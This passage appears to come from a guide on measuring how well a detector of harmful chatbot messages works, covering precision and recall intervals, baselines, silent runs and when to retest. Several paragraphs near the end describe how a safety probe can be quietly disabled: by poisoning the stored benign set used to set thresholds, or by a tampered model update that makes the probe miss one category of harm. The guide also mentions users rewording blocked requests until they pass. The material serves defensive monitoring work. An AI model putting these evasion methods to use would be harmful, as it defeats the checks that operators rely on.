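Before labelling anything, the company can compare alarm rates between groups of customers to look for uneven treatment. Suppose the detector flags 1,800 of 190,000 English messages (0.9%) and 200 of 10,000 Spanish ones (2%). Spanish messages may be harmful more often, or the detector may make more mistakes in Spanish. Labelling 100 flagged messages in each language will usually show which, if the difference is large. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages contains only about 150 in Spanish, far too few to estimate recall in that language.

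The company can compare the detector's recall with that of a simple baseline without knowing how many harmful messages both tools missed. Both run on the same messages, so the ratio of their recalls is the ratio of the numbers of harmful messages they catch. If the company sets its keyword filter to flag 2,000 of the May messages too, and 15 of 500 labelled alarms are harmful, the filter caught about 60 harmful messages. The detector caught about 240, so its recall is about four times the filter's, with an interval of about 2.3 to 7, even though the detector's recall itself could be from 29% to 85%.

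A baseline with low overall recall may still be worth keeping. Tehabsim and colleagues tried windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's text is, a few words at a time. At a nominal FPR of 5%, it caught on average only 12% to 25% of prompts across the twelve attack families. But on three of the four chat models it caught every prompt from the SAA family. These prompts have suffixes that look like gibberish, and MTK often missed them. The company should check which harmful messages only the baseline flags. If it runs both tools, it has to measure their combined FPR, because each adds false alarms of its own.

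### Run the detector silently, then decide

After testing on stored messages, the company runs the detector on live messages for a month without acting on its alarms. This can reveal faults that don't appear in stored data, such as long messages being cut short before they reach the detector or scores arriving too late to be useful. It also shows how much the number of alarms varies from day to day, and with a few hundred labels, the company can check whether precision has held. The company should decide beforehand what to do if a labeller finds a serious threat, since ignoring it for the sake of the test would be hard to defend.

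A silent run can't show how people react once the detector acts. Someone whose request is blocked may reword it until it passes, so recall against determined users can fall after launch. This matters less when alarms go to a reviewer and the sender sees nothing.

Suppose June brings 2,300 alarms, within the reviewers' limit of 2,500, and precision is still about 12%. The detector passes the company's rule on precision, because the whole interval is above 5%. It also passes the comparison with the keyword filter and stays within the 3% limit for any customer group. It does not yet pass on recall, because the interval of 29% to 85% includes the 40% minimum. Under the rule, the company must then label 9,000 more messages, which takes about 75 hours. If those messages contain harm at the same rate as the first 3,000, the recall interval narrows to 41% to 70%, and the company adopts the detector.

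If the new batch contained 15 harmful messages instead of nine, the estimate would be 45%, but the interval would again include 40%. The company would then have to reject the detector or admit that it was changing its rule.

### When to test again

The result applies to one detector, one threshold and one population of users. Some changes call for new labels, while others can be checked with stored messages:

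| What has changed | What stored messages can show | What needs new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's model, its instructions or the detector | Changes in the FPR, and in recall for stored kinds of harm | Recall for other kinds of harm |
| The users, languages or product | Very little | FPR and precision on the new traffic |
| The alarm rate | Whether the detector itself has changed | Whether the new alarms are true |
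| The methods of attack | Nothing | Recall on examples of the new attack |

A model update is the easiest change to check, by running stored harmless messages through the new model. The stored set should be a random sample of all harmless messages, including ones the detector wrongly flagged. If it contained only messages that passed, the FPR would start at zero, and those messages may differ from the ones that cause false alarms. Yan and colleagues point out the same problem with using safe runs that a monitor accepted as training examples for finding its false alarms.

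A separate set of harmless messages that sound dangerous is also useful to keep. Shire and Kim compared a probe before and after an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini. The FPR on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged safe prompts written to sound harmful 2.2 times as often. For a security company whose ordinary questions sound harmful, the update would have roughly doubled the false alarms.

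The stored set needs protection because someone who can write to it can nearly disable the detector without touching the detector itself. Shire and Kim added harmful prompts with very high scores to a set of 1,000 benign ones and used it to recalculate thresholds for an FPR of 1%. Such a threshold allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to trigger an alarm. Ten harmful prompts used up this allowance and pushed the threshold above every benign score, and the probes then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

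Stored harmless messages also can't reveal a loss of recall on one kind of harm. In another experiment, Shire and Kim acted as an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompts. They succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC nor a check on benign prompts revealed this. A check on 47 to 99 stored harmful prompts per category detected every case. They designed this check after the attacks, so it is untested against an attacker who knows about it. But storing a few dozen labelled examples of each kind of harm takes little work, and testing the probe on them would also reveal accidental losses.

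The company can notice a change in the alarm rate without labelling any messages. It expects about 67 alarms a day, and if alarms were independent, chance alone would rarely take the number above 90. Real alarms come in clusters, so the silent month is a better guide to what is normal. When the rate rises, labelling 100 of the new alarms helps to find the cause. Lower precision probably means that the detector is raising more false alarms, while higher precision probably means that more harmful messages are arriving.

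The company should not simply raise the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal, because that would make the detector weakest during a wave of attacks. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule, which keeps the share of traffic a probe flags the same before and after a model update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% over the same period, the probes' TPR fell to between 20% and 32%. When the share rose to 25% instead, TPR was below 7%.

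Some changes go unnoticed because missed messages don't raise alarms. The company should therefore label a small random sample of unflagged messages every month. At 250 a month, it would have another 3,000 labeled messages after a year.

### What a few hundred labels can do

Suppose a small organisation receives 20,000 messages a month and can label 400. Its detector flags 200 messages, or 1%, so the organisation knows without any labels that the FPR can't be much above 1%. It can then label 100 of the flagged messages to estimate the precision. If 15 are harmful, the estimate is 15%, with an interval of 9% to 24%, which is enough to decide whether the flagged messages are worth reading.

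Labelling 250 unflagged messages would not give the organisation a useful estimate of recall, and the labels would be more useful elsewhere. Even if none of the 250 were harmful, up to 1.2% of all unflagged messages, or about 236, could still be harmful. The detector caught about 30 harmful messages, so its recall could be as low as 11%.

An organisation can compare two detectors by setting each to flag 200 messages from the same traffic and labelling all the flagged messages. If one finds 30 harmful messages and the other 45, the second caught 1.5 times as many. With counts this small, the difference could be partly luck, so the organisation should repeat the comparison the following month if the choice matters. It can also plant 50 examples of the harm it fears most in the traffic. If a detector catches 40 of them, its recall for that kind of message is probably between 66% and 90%.

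A few dozen labels are enough to rule out a common problem. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts graded by people, with no fault found, are enough to conclude that fewer than 5% have one, if the graders notice 80% of faults. This is the rule of three with an allowance for imperfect labels:

labels needed ≈ 3 / (highest acceptable share × sensitivity of the labeller)

For a language model that notices only half of the faults, the number rises to 120. An organisation could use the same calculation to check that fewer than 5% of its unflagged messages are harmful. That is very weak assurance for a detector of rare attacks, but it could be enough for a detector of AI-written product reviews, where a fifth of all reviews may be AI-written.
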